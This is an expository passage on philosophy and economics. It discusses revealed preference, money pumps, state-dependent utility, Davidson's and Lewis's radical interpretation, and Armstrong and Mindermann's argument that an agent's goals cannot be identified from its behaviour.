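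A subject can score highly without choosing well. Someone who put everything in the first account every time would score a perfect 1, because his choices would be consistent with caring only about points in that account. Yet when those points cost twice as much as the others, he would be choosing an even chance of, say, 50 points when he could have had an even chance of 100. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added to each subject's record a mirror image with the accounts swapped, and computed the index again. The average fell to 0.733. The mirror test assumes that nobody cares which account pays, so it restricts what people may want as well as testing whether their choices are consistent.

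A subject with stable preferences can still get a low score. He may slip with the mouse, or use a shortcut because the best choice is too hard to work out. He may also be maximising a utility function that depends on something the experimenter didn't record. For example, if he judges each payment against what he expects, and his expectations shift during the session, his choices can conflict even though he got what he wanted each time.

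### Choosing only what one can justify

*Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2008) describes another way for stable preferences to produce inconsistent choices. Its agent, Dee, has one set of preferences and several *rationales*, which are rankings she can use to justify a choice. She may take an option only if at least one rationale ranks it highest among the available options. She takes the option she most prefers from those that pass this test.

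Suppose Dee would rather see a film than stay at work, and would rather stay at work than visit a colleague in hospital, but she chooses only options that she can justify with a rationale that ranks them first. One rationale is that her work is urgent, which ranks work first. Another is that work can wait but a sick colleague comes before entertainment, which ranks the hospital first, the film second and work third. If her only options are the film and work, the second rationale justifies the film. When she learns that the colleague can have visitors, neither rationale ranks the film first, so she stays at work. Adding an option she doesn't take has reversed her choice between the film and work, which breaks the weak axiom.

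Dee's choices can even be circular. In a 1979 study of discrimination, some people chose film 1 alone over film 2 alone, film 2 alone over film 1 beside a person in a wheelchair, and film 1 beside that person over film 1 alone. Cherepanov and colleagues explain this by supposing that these people had an ordinary ranking of preferences and wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair, but could justify doing so only when the films were different.

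The model fits an agent's choices if and only if they meet a condition called the *weak weak axiom of revealed preference*, so even someone with many excuses can't choose in just any way. If Dee takes x when only x and y are available, and also takes x from some larger set that includes y, then she must not take y from any set in between. For instance, she can't choose the film over work, then work when the hospital is added, and then the film again when a trip to the gym is added as well.

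To see why, suppose she did. If some rationale puts the film first among all four options, it also puts the film first when some of the others are missing. So she could have justified the film when the options were film, work and hospital. She took work instead, so she must prefer work. The rationale that justified work would also justify it against the film alone, so she should have taken work when those were the only two options, but she took the film.

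Refuting the looser model takes more evidence. Choices between two options at a time can never break the new condition, so the collector's three swaps of paintings are compatible with it. To test whether an agent is choosing what it can justify, an interpreter has to watch it choose from sets of three or more options.

### Whether people treat a breach as a mistake

It is harder to say that people who break a condition went wrong by their own standards if they would stand by their choices after seeing the conflict. Savage at first made the same choices as Allais, then reversed one of them and wrote, "I have corrected an error." In 1974, however, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects arguments for the conditions, and many still broke them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, report that Humphrey and Kruse found the same in 2024 after giving subjects Savage's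 own arguments.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first explained six rules of choice to 110 subjects, most of them students at Ohio State University. They used coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each rule, a subject decided whether to have it applied for her or to choose for herself, knowing that the decision could affect her pay. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenter, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A". About 85% of subjects accepted the standard rules and about 10% accepted the opposites.

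The subjects made 33 choices among lotteries that had led people to break such rules in earlier studies. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed each subject where her choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted, and let her change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of cases subjects changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule and kept their choices in 13%, and changed nothing in 37%.

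Nielsen and Rehbeck count a breach of a rule as a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood it. By that standard, nearly half the breaches were mistakes. But Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data separately for each of the six standard rules, testing whether subjects revised their choices more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this for only two rules.

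| Condition | Accepted the rule | Broke it, among those who accepted | More revision than for the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a rejected lottery should not change the choice | 83% | 38% | Yes |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | Yes |
| Mixing both lotteries equally with a third should not change the choice (independence) | 83% | 75% | No clear evidence |
| Changing a part that both lotteries share should not change the choice | 82% | 24% | No clear evidence |
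| Take a lottery that gives better chances at every level of prize | 90% | 85% | No clear evidence |
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 85% | 46% | No clear evidence |

(The subjects had more opportunities to break some rules than others, so the third column doesn't rank the rules by difficulty.)

Bayle and colleagues also tested the condition in the top row, Sen's property α applied to lotteries, in a new online experiment with 451 people. The main results held up, though the effects were smaller. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise breaches of the conditions that involve mixtures of lotteries, even when someone points them out. This doesn't explain the result in the last row, which concerns the simplest rule. Perhaps people who were nearly indifferent the first time saw nothing to correct.

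People may also revise their choices partly to avoid going back on a rule they have just accepted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, in which people accept an abstract rule before they see where it leads, with that of Humphrey and Kruse, who confront them directly. There is fair evidence that many people who break transitivity do so against their own standards, but the evidence points the other way for independence, which the Allais choices break.

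### Money pumps

A critic may want to say that inconsistent preferences are irrational even if the person is content with them. The best-known argument is that someone could use them to take her money. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean in 1955 has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
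| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate holds contract A. She prefers C to A because it pays much more, B to C because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and A to B for the same reason. The dean lets her swap A for C in return for a $20 bribe, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for a third. She now holds contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

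A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid the $60 loss. She can see that if she holds B, she will pay to get A back. So when she holds C, she is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A and $60 less. She prefers C, so she stops there, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to the original.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let her keep A and make no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C for free, and if she refuses everything, she keeps A. She knows all this in advance, so she reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C over A. At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her choice now is between A with $20 less and B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays to keep A, even though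 she could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

The argument needs two assumptions that she could reject. She might say that A minus $20 is a worse outcome when she could have kept A than when she could not. Gustafsson blocks this with his principle for when outcomes count as the same, so the difficulties with that principle also affect his argument. She might also resolve at the start to refuse all three offers and then keep to her plan, even though she prefers C when the last offer comes. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still open to her can affect what it is rational to do.

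In *Rational choice*, Ahmed proposes a standard that allows some circular preferences. Someone's dispositions to choose are irrational if they could lead her, through a series of choices, to an outcome she would have rejected if she had chosen from all the outcomes at the start. For example, a guest wants exactly one glass of wine, but always takes the larger amount when offered two amounts. If his host offers one glass and then another, he will end up with none or two, and he can see for himself that something is wrong.

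Suppose a woman would accept one unit of pain for $2, and then a second for another $2, but would rather have no pain and no money than two units at once for $4. Her preferences form a circle. If she would be willing to take any of the three outcomes when choosing freely among them, she has no reason to regret getting any of them. On this view, the dean's candidate goes wrong only if, besides having circular preferences, she would actually pay the $20, since she would never choose A minus $20 when A was also available.

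### Preferences with gaps

People who make the coherence arguments discussed earlier go further than Gustafsson, often citing theorems that supposedly prove that any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to losses of this kind. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that there are no such theorems. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about losses. Other results are about sure losses, but they either restrict only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive.

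Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how a rational agent behaves. Thornley thinks the weakest point is *completeness*, the condition that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and someone offers to swap them for her long-lost wedding album. She has no preference between the two, and she still has none if the dollar is taken away. This means she isn't indifferent, as completeness would require, because if she were, she would prefer the album once the dollar was gone.

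She could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she will then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy protects her against every money pump for completeness, and it never requires her to act against a preference.

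The policy makes her second choice depend on an option that is no longer available, which Gustafsson's assumption forbids. So Thornley and Gustafsson disagree about whether a rational agent may consider what it has given up. Thornley's view seems plausible for the woman with the album, because she has no preference that the policy overrides. But it doesn't help the dean's candidate, because she has a definite preference between every two contracts. To keep A, she would have to refuse C when she prefers it.

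### Who has to be consistent

These arguments assume that a person has one set of preferences that someone could exploit. Kim doubts this in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*. He describes an experiment in which students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days' holiday. Most chose the better-paid job. But when the experimenters asked what salary would make the job with 5 days' holiday as good as the other, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday. Psychologists have found many such reversals and often conclude that people construct their preferences in response to the question.

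Kim argues that rationality can't require consistency across every possible decision, because nobody can grasp all the outcomes. He would require it only within a particular decision, relative to the agent's goals, and allow people to be more or less rational overall. Our limited grasp of outcomes is a good reason not to demand a complete ranking of all possible lives, but it is a weaker excuse for the dean's candidate, who has to keep only three contracts in mind.

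In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) accepts that the candidate who loses $60 has made a mistake, but denies that she must therefore give up her circular preferences. Decision theorists usually judge an agent's acts by her preferences among complete outcomes. Thoma argues that the money-pump argument fails by this standard, and that it seems convincing only because we are thinking of the simpler things the candidate wants, such as money and prestige. She ends up with the same contract and prestige but $60 less, so she has served these simpler desires badly.

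But if her desires are the standard, she can avoid the loss in other ways. She can act against her preference once by refusing the dean's last offer, or change her preferences for the afternoon and return to them later. Neither is irrational as long as it serves her basic desires. Thoma finds only one good argument against these evasions. If preferences are dispositions to choose, and the candidate also wants her dispositions to be stable over time and across situations, then making exceptions would frustrate that desire, and she does best not to have circular preferences at all. Thoma argues that the independence condition, too, applies only to people who want this stability.

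A moderate Humean might welcome this result, because it derives consistency from something the agent wants. The result also means that only agents who have this desire are required to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects mostly accepted transitivity as a rule for their choices, which suggests that many people have a similar desire, although someone can accept a rule for a few lotteries without wanting stable dispositions in general. If Thoma is right, a critic who knows that the collector wanted his $30 can tell him that he should not have paid for all three swaps, but needs further evidence about what he wants before telling him to rank his paintings.

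## Separating what the agent wants from what it believes

Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, as Romeo's did, so an observer may be unsure what an agent wants even when its choices are perfectly consistent. More observations often reveal which beliefs and wants led to a choice, but some different combinations of beliefs and wants would lead to the same choice on every bet an observer could offer.

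### Ramsey's method

A person's bets depend on both how likely she thinks she is to win and how much she values the prizes, so an observer needs to know one to work out the other from her bets. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way around this problem. It starts with an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads.

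1. Find a neutral proposition that she thinks is as likely as not. Suppose she prefers a weekend in Paris to a book. Offer her Paris if the coin lands heads and the book if it lands tails, or the reverse. If she is indifferent and her degree of belief in heads is b, then

   b · u(Paris) + (1 − b) · u(book) = b · u(book) + (1 − b) · u(Paris)

   which simplifies to (2b − 1)(u(Paris) − u(book)) = 0. She prefers Paris, so the second factor isn't zero, and b must be 1/2.

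2. Use the coin to measure utilities. Let Paris have a utility of 1 and the book 0. If she likes a certain dinner exactly as much as the coin gamble, the dinner has a utility of 0.5. A prize she likes as much as an even gamble between the dinner and Paris has a utility of 0.75, and so on.

3. Use the utilities to measure her other beliefs. Offer her Paris if a certain horse wins a race and the book if it loses. If she likes this exactly as much as the prize worth 0.75, her degree of belief that the horse will win is 0.75.

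The derivation in *Notes to Frank Ramsey* relies on neutrality, which means that each prize is worth the same whether the proposition is true or false. Suppose the observer used "it will rain in Paris" instead of the coin, and the agent values the weekend above the book by 1 unit in dry weather but by only a third of a unit in rain. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, then b/3 = 1 − b, so b, her confidence in rain, is 75%. An observer who assumed neutrality would wrongly conclude that it is 50%.

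To avoid this mistake, he has to know which propositions are neutral for her. Some of Ramsey's followers count a proposition as neutral if she is indifferent to swapping the prizes, whatever they are. But if rain makes the difference in value between any two prizes a third as large, "it will rain in Paris" passes that test too. Baccelli (2019) argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that Ramsey's method therefore assumes a solution to the problem instead of supplying one.

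### Savage's theorem and a bet on illness

Savage's theorem needs no neutral proposition. It starts from preferences among all possible acts, where an act can assign any outcome to any state. If these preferences meet his conditions, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Here u gives an outcome the same utility in every state. Without that restriction, the probabilities are no longer unique. Take any other probabilities Q that are above zero in every state where P is, and let the utility of outcome x in state Sᵢ be

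vᵢ(x) = (P(Sᵢ) / Q(Sᵢ)) · u(x)

When we multiply vᵢ(x) by Q(Sᵢ), the Qs cancel, so every act has the same expected utility as before.

Suppose Nora is waiting to hear whether she has a serious illness. She is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if she is ill and one that pays $100 if she is well, and the same is true of any other sum. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Probability of being ill | Probability of being well | Utility of money if ill | Utility of money if well |
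|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 0.5 | u | u |
| Second description | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.625u | 2.5u |

On the second description, a bet that pays x if she is ill and y if she is well has an expected utility of 0.8 · 0.625u(x) + 0.2 · 2.5u(y) = 0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y), exactly as on the first. In the first case, Nora thinks she is as likely to be ill as well, and money would be equally useful to her either way. In the second, she is fairly sure that she is ill, but expects to be too unwell to enjoy the money, so it would be worth only a quarter as much to her. We could equally suppose that she thinks illness unlikely but would badly need the money for treatment. (None of this concerns how bad the illness itself would be, which is the same whichever bet she takes.)

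New evidence doesn't show which description is correct either. Suppose she gets a test result that is three times as likely if she is ill. If she revises her beliefs in the standard way, her probability of illness rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the first description and from 0.8 to about 0.92 on the second. Both descriptions then imply that she will give money in illness three times as much weight as money in health when choosing between bets.

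Savage's conditions rule out some ways utility can depend on the state. For example, if Nora prefers a wheelchair to a holiday when ill but the reverse when well, she violates the condition that outcomes rank the same in every state. But multiplying all her utilities in one state by the same positive number doesn't change how she ranks outcomes in that state. For this reason, *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* says we can't test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's real degrees of belief, even if she has such degrees and meets all his conditions.

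An observer might try to solve the problem by treating "$100 while ill" and "$100 while well" as different outcomes. Savage's theorem then requires Nora to have preferences about an act that gives her "$100 while ill" even if she is well. In a more extreme example from Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone would need a preference about an act with the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

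Such cases are common. When the stranger at Newcomb's boxes accepts side bets on whether the closed box is full, an extra $100 will mean less to her if the box is full, because she is then about to become a millionaire. Her bets may therefore make her seem less confident that the box is full than she is.

### Choices that change the probabilities

The economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that an observer can better separate an agent's wants from its beliefs if the agent can influence the states. Suppose the first description of Nora is correct, and a free precaution would lower her probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.2. Before the precaution, her probability of illness in the second description is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times that in the first, and her probability of health is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times that in the first. To match her bets after the precaution, the new probabilities would have to be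 multiplied by the same numbers, which gives 0.2 · 1.6 = 0.32 and 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32. These add up to 0.64 instead of 1, so they can't be probabilities, and the second description fails.

Baccelli proves more generally that the probabilities are unique if the agent can influence the states in enough independent ways. The proof assumes that the value of an outcome may depend on the state but not on the act. The method would fail if, for instance, taking the precaution changed how much Nora would enjoy money while ill. It also can't determine the agent's probabilities for states she can't influence, such as the contents of the closed box.

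Baccelli also shows that, under the same assumptions, an observer can sometimes identify the beliefs of agents who can't influence the states. This can work for agents who judge each act by whichever of several probability functions makes it look worst, instead of maximising expected utility, because the probabilities they use change from act to act. But the range of probabilities an observer infers from such choices may partly reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty. For agents who maximise expected utility and can't influence the states, the problem of separating beliefs from desires remains.

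### Whether the description is true of the agent

Even if an observer found a single pair of probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's choices, the agent might only choose as if it had them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of a bank machine, which we can describe as if it were a human clerk with a tireless work ethic.

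They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain act would endanger her, yet he still does what will keep her safe. An observer who relied on the theorem would credit him with the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

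To rule out such cases, the observer needs a further assumption linking the theorem's numbers to the agent's attitudes. If the assumption is empirical, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. For example, many people would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If the observer instead defines utilities and degrees of belief as whatever numbers the theorem supplies, the assumption can't be false. But then everyone who has utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so there is no point in advising anyone to do so.

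Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note the possible reply that satisfying decision theory is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. A functionalist could add that the injured Holmes doesn't want Adler to be in danger, because nothing in him leads him to endanger her. But as the philosopher David Christensen points out, beliefs and desires are connected to much besides choice, including fear, anger and memory. If Holmes is delighted whenever Adler is in danger, that is evidence of a desire he doesn't act on. This seems a good reason to let the observer use evidence besides choices.

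Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that choices don't even establish that someone's degrees of belief are probabilities. Suppose an ordinary agent believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. Zynda describes a rival whose degree of belief is always 9P + 1, so that it is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for no rain. The rival multiplies each degree of belief by the utility of the outcome, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. For an act with a utility of 10 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, the two agents calculate

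ordinary agent: 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 2 = 4.4

rival: (3.7 · 10 − 10) + (7.3 · 2 − 2) = 39.6

The rival's figure is always nine times the ordinary agent's, so they rank all acts in the same way. (Zynda's rival also uses a different decision rule, which is hard to infer from choices for similar reasons.)

Alan Hájek replied that 9P + 1 is not a probability function, so the rival breaks the requirement that rational degrees of belief be probabilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that this assumes only one set of numbers can correctly describe a person's beliefs. Numbers only represent beliefs, so 0.3 and 3.7 may describe the same state of mind, as 20°C and 68°F describe the same temperature. On this view, Zynda's rival describes the same beliefs on a different scale, but the two descriptions of Nora differ because she thinks illness more likely than health in only one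 of them.

Zynda responded by treating as real only what all the rival descriptions have in common, such as that the agent thinks one thing more likely than another. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. We would choose instantly between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but we would hesitate between staking it on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that our degrees of belief are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. If we count descriptions like Nora's among the rivals, Zynda's proposal discards even the ranking of states by likelihood, because the rivals then agree only on which states have zero probability.

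### Davidson's charity

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis tried to solve the problem by adding principles for interpreting people. Both admired Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people have preferences between any two propositions, including ones they can't make true. Its representation theorem doesn't need acts like Savage's, but it doesn't supply unique probabilities either. Suppose an employee will be promoted, keep her job or lose it:

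| | Promotion | Same job | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| First description: utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second description: probability | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Second description: utility | 1 | 0 | −3 |

On the second description, she is more optimistic but dreads dismissal more. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a piece of news is the average utility of the possibilities it leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. "You won't be promoted" is worth −0.3/0.7 = −0.43 on the first description and −0.45/0.55 = −0.82 on the second. The order of all such pieces of news by value is the same on both descriptions, but she thinks promotion more likely than keeping the same job on only one of them.

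Davidson thought that asking an agent what she wants and believes would not be enough to separate the two, because her answers are further behaviour to interpret, and the observer also needs to know what her words mean. Mongin (2011) explains this argument in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun*, but is more optimistic than Davidson that decision theory can overcome some of the limits of everyday psychology.

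Davidson proposed to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together. Without knowing what the speaker's sentences mean, the interpreter observes which ones she would rather have true, and uses Jeffrey's theory to infer which ones she believes. He then applies the *principle of charity*, giving her words the meanings that make as many of the sentences she believes true as possible. For instance, if she believes "Il pleut" whenever it is raining around her, he takes the sentence to mean that it is raining.

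Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the first step fails. Suppose one description of the agent gives one sentence a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, while a second description reverses these numbers. If people hold a sentence true when they give it a probability above 0.5, the interpreter doesn't know which of the two the agent holds true. He therefore can't tell which sentences he should interpret as true under the principle of charity.

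A looser kind of charity may still help an interpreter who already understands Nora's language. If he knows her doctor told her that 80% of people with her symptoms are ill, he can assume she believes it and conclude that money would be worth less to her if she were ill. But she may be refusing to face the news, in which case the first description could be correct.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974) imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational by the standards of decision theory. Another, called charity, is that Karl should have the beliefs and desires we would have in his place. His beliefs should be reasonable given his evidence, and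 his desires should be ones that someone with basic values like ours could have developed from his life and training.

The first principle rules out little without the second. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, on one reading of the two principles, anything Karl does trivially confirms them. This is correct if the interpreter may revise his view of what is reasonable to fit each new act, for the same reason that he can always find a utility function over whole histories that fits Karl's behaviour. So charity has to favour some attributions before the interpreter sees what Karl does.

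Lewis later gave a more radical example of what can happen without it. Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, reconstructs the argument using unobserved emeralds. Suppose a dealer can buy a mine or keep her money, which has a utility of 5. She is 90% confident that the emeralds in the mine are green, which would have a utility of 10, and 10% confident that they are blue, which would have a utility of 0, so buying has an expected utility of 9. We could instead describe her as certain that the emeralds are blue and as giving a mine of blue emeralds a utility of 9. Either way, she buys the mine. We can make a similar change for every other act open to her, so that all her choices fit someone who is certain that unobserved emeralds are blue.

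Savage's theorem seems to rule this out, because Savage would offer her a choice between a bet that pays if the emeralds are green and one that pays if they are blue, and she chooses the first. But if outcomes are complete histories, we can say that she is certain she will lose the bet on green, and values losing it more than winning the bet on blue. Schwarz traces the conflict to how the two theories define acts and outcomes. Savage's bets reveal her beliefs only if a prize is worth the same to her whichever bet it comes from, much as Nora's bets reveal hers only if money is worth the same to her whether she is sick or healthy.

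Evidence alone doesn't settle the dealer's beliefs either. All the emeralds she has seen were green, but they were also all *grue*, which means either already observed and green, or not yet observed and blue. Lewis answered that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Green is more natural than grue, so the interpreter should assume that she expects unobserved emeralds to be green unless her behaviour gives him a reason not to. Lewis applied the same idea to basic desires. It is better to interpret someone as wanting a long life than as wanting a long life if she wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was.

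Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that these principles are enough. To judge whether Karl's beliefs are reasonable, an interpreter has to know what evidence Karl has and how likely he thought various things before he got it, and both are facts about his mind. Naturalness can't help an interpreter choose between probabilities, since both descriptions of Nora concern an ordinary illness. These are serious objections to Lewis's project of starting from physical facts alone, but they matter less to an observer who can already assume that Nora heard and understood her doctor.

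In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is one of many creatures of the same kind. This suggests an answer to the case of Holmes. If Holmes's state usually leads people to endanger others, it may count as a desire to endanger them even though it doesn't have this effect on him.

### Whether charity favours some ultimate preferences

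A Humean can accept the parts of charity that concern belief, because Humeans hold that reason can judge beliefs. Using these parts, an interpreter can work out much of what an agent wants. Once he has established that Nora thinks illness 80% likely, he can infer from her bets how much less she values money when ill, without judging whether it is reasonable to value money that way.

But an interpreter who knows what Nora believes can't always tell from her choices what she wants. If she was born on a Tuesday and knows it, she will make the same choices whether she wants a long life or has Lewis's strange alternative desire. To conclude that she wants a long life, the interpreter has to favour some ultimate preferences over others.

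He can do so without calling the strange desire unreasonable. Hardly anyone has ever shown a special interest in Mondays and even numbers of weeks, so Nora probably doesn't have one. This judgement is based on what people are like, and it would be different for creatures with different habits. But it assumes there is already a fact about what Nora wants, which the interpreter could get wrong.

Lewis's proposal is more ambitious, since the constraints are supposed to help determine what Karl wants. If no further fact makes the ordinary desire the right one to attribute, the interpreter can't defend it as merely more probable. He has to say it is a better candidate because of what it is a desire for, which comes close to saying that some ultimate preferences are more reasonable than others. A Humean could answer that even if a desire is a poor candidate for attribution, having it need not be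 a fault. The constraints also only favour the ordinary desire, so Karl could still have the strange one if enough of his behaviour pointed to it.

Neither approach to charity explains why the stranger at the boxes left the $1,000 behind. Wanting money and wanting not to look greedy are both common and easy to understand, and her beliefs about the predictor could be the same in either case. If she wanted only the money, her way of making decisions must explain her choice.

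## Separating what the agent wants from how it decides

Suppose the stranger takes only the closed box, and the observer knows that she trusts the predictor's record. He still can't tell what she wants, because he doesn't know how she turns her wants into choices. Each of these combinations would lead her to leave the $1,000 behind:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| As much money as possible | By the evidential rule |
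| Above all, not to look greedy | By the causal rule |
| As much money as possible | By doing the opposite of what the causal rule recommends |
| As little money as possible | By doing the opposite of what the evidential rule recommends |

The last two combinations are absurd, but they fit her choice as well as the others do. If an observer assumes that people may decide badly in any way at all, the observer can attribute any goals to them.

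### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) state this problem precisely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent's behaviour by its *policy*, π, which specifies what it does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each act in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

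The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Such a planner ignores the agent's goals, which may seem like cheating. We could instead use a planner that returns π for this one reward function and the best possible policy for every other. An agent with this planner would have acted rationally if it had wanted anything else.

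Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. If he also knew that the agent always chose optimally, he could remove most of the uncertainty about its goals by watching it in enough different environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three pairs that are compatible with any policy:

- An *indifferent* planner, which follows π regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything. The agent wants nothing.
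- A *greedy* planner, which takes the act with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π selects and 0 for any other act. The agent wants only to do what it does, much as in the recipe for utility over whole histories.
- An *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the act with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π selects and 0 for any other act. The agent hates everything it does and always does the worst thing it can.

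They call these pairs degenerate, because they fit the behaviour without explaining it.

### An agent with two buttons

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a simple agent, H, that can press button B(0) or button B(1). H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. If someone else presses a third button, X, H switches to B(1), and if they press X again, it switches back. After a fixed number of turns it shuts down.

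Suppose H runs for ten turns and someone presses X once, after the sixth. H then presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. Here are five accounts of what it wanted:

| What H wants | How H decides | Reward it gets | Most it could have got |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Rationally, until X overrides it | 6 | 10 |
| To press B(1) | Rationally, once X frees it | 4 | 10 |
| To press B(0) before X and B(1) after | Rationally throughout | 10 | 10 |
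| Nothing | By following its program regardless | 0 | 0 |
| Not to press B(0) before X or B(1) after | By always doing the worst thing | −10 | 0 |

Armstrong gives a story for each of the first three rows. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery, releasing H from tiresome social obligations, or changing which button gives H pleasure. The last three rows are the degenerate pairs, so the third row is both a degenerate pair and a sensible account of someone whose tastes have changed. An observer therefore can't reject a pair just because it has the greedy form.

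One commenter objected that the framework doesn't apply to H, and compared H to a pen. A pen leaves marks on paper until you press a button to retract its tip, but nobody asks what the pen wants. Armstrong replied that many human values are like H's behaviour, in that possibly irrelevant considerations can sway them. He also mentioned a chess program that goes out of its way to keep its bishops. It may want to keep them, or it may want to win and overestimate how much bishops help.

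### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. They argue that even an observer who prefers simple explanations can't identify the agent's goals.

The argument begins with the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function compatible with the policy. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of 0 for everything. If the original program has 10,000 characters and the additions take 100, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,100. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest.

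We can reverse an agent's goals with even less added complexity. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour as (p, R) and adds only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a woman who wants money and is good at making it from one who wants to be poor and always does what least serves that goal.

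Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, which the policy does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that nobody has found a simple way to settle the question in thousands of years of trying.

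This conjecture is less secure than the proof. A reasonable pair is surely complex, but so is any program that reproduces everything a person would do. The conjecture depends on whether some program can produce the behaviour more briefly than one that describes the person's wants and reasoning. If her wants and reasoning really did produce it, there may be no such program. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, and an observer who always chose the shortest program would be right, but only because of a tiny difference in length.

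Such differences depend on the programming language. The reversed pair could be the shorter one in a language that has a short word for avoiding things and needs a minus sign to express pursuing them. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs can differ only by a limited amount, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. But we can choose languages that make the translator as long as we like. For example, we could invent a language that abbreviates the reasonable pair to "0" and makes every other pair extremely long.

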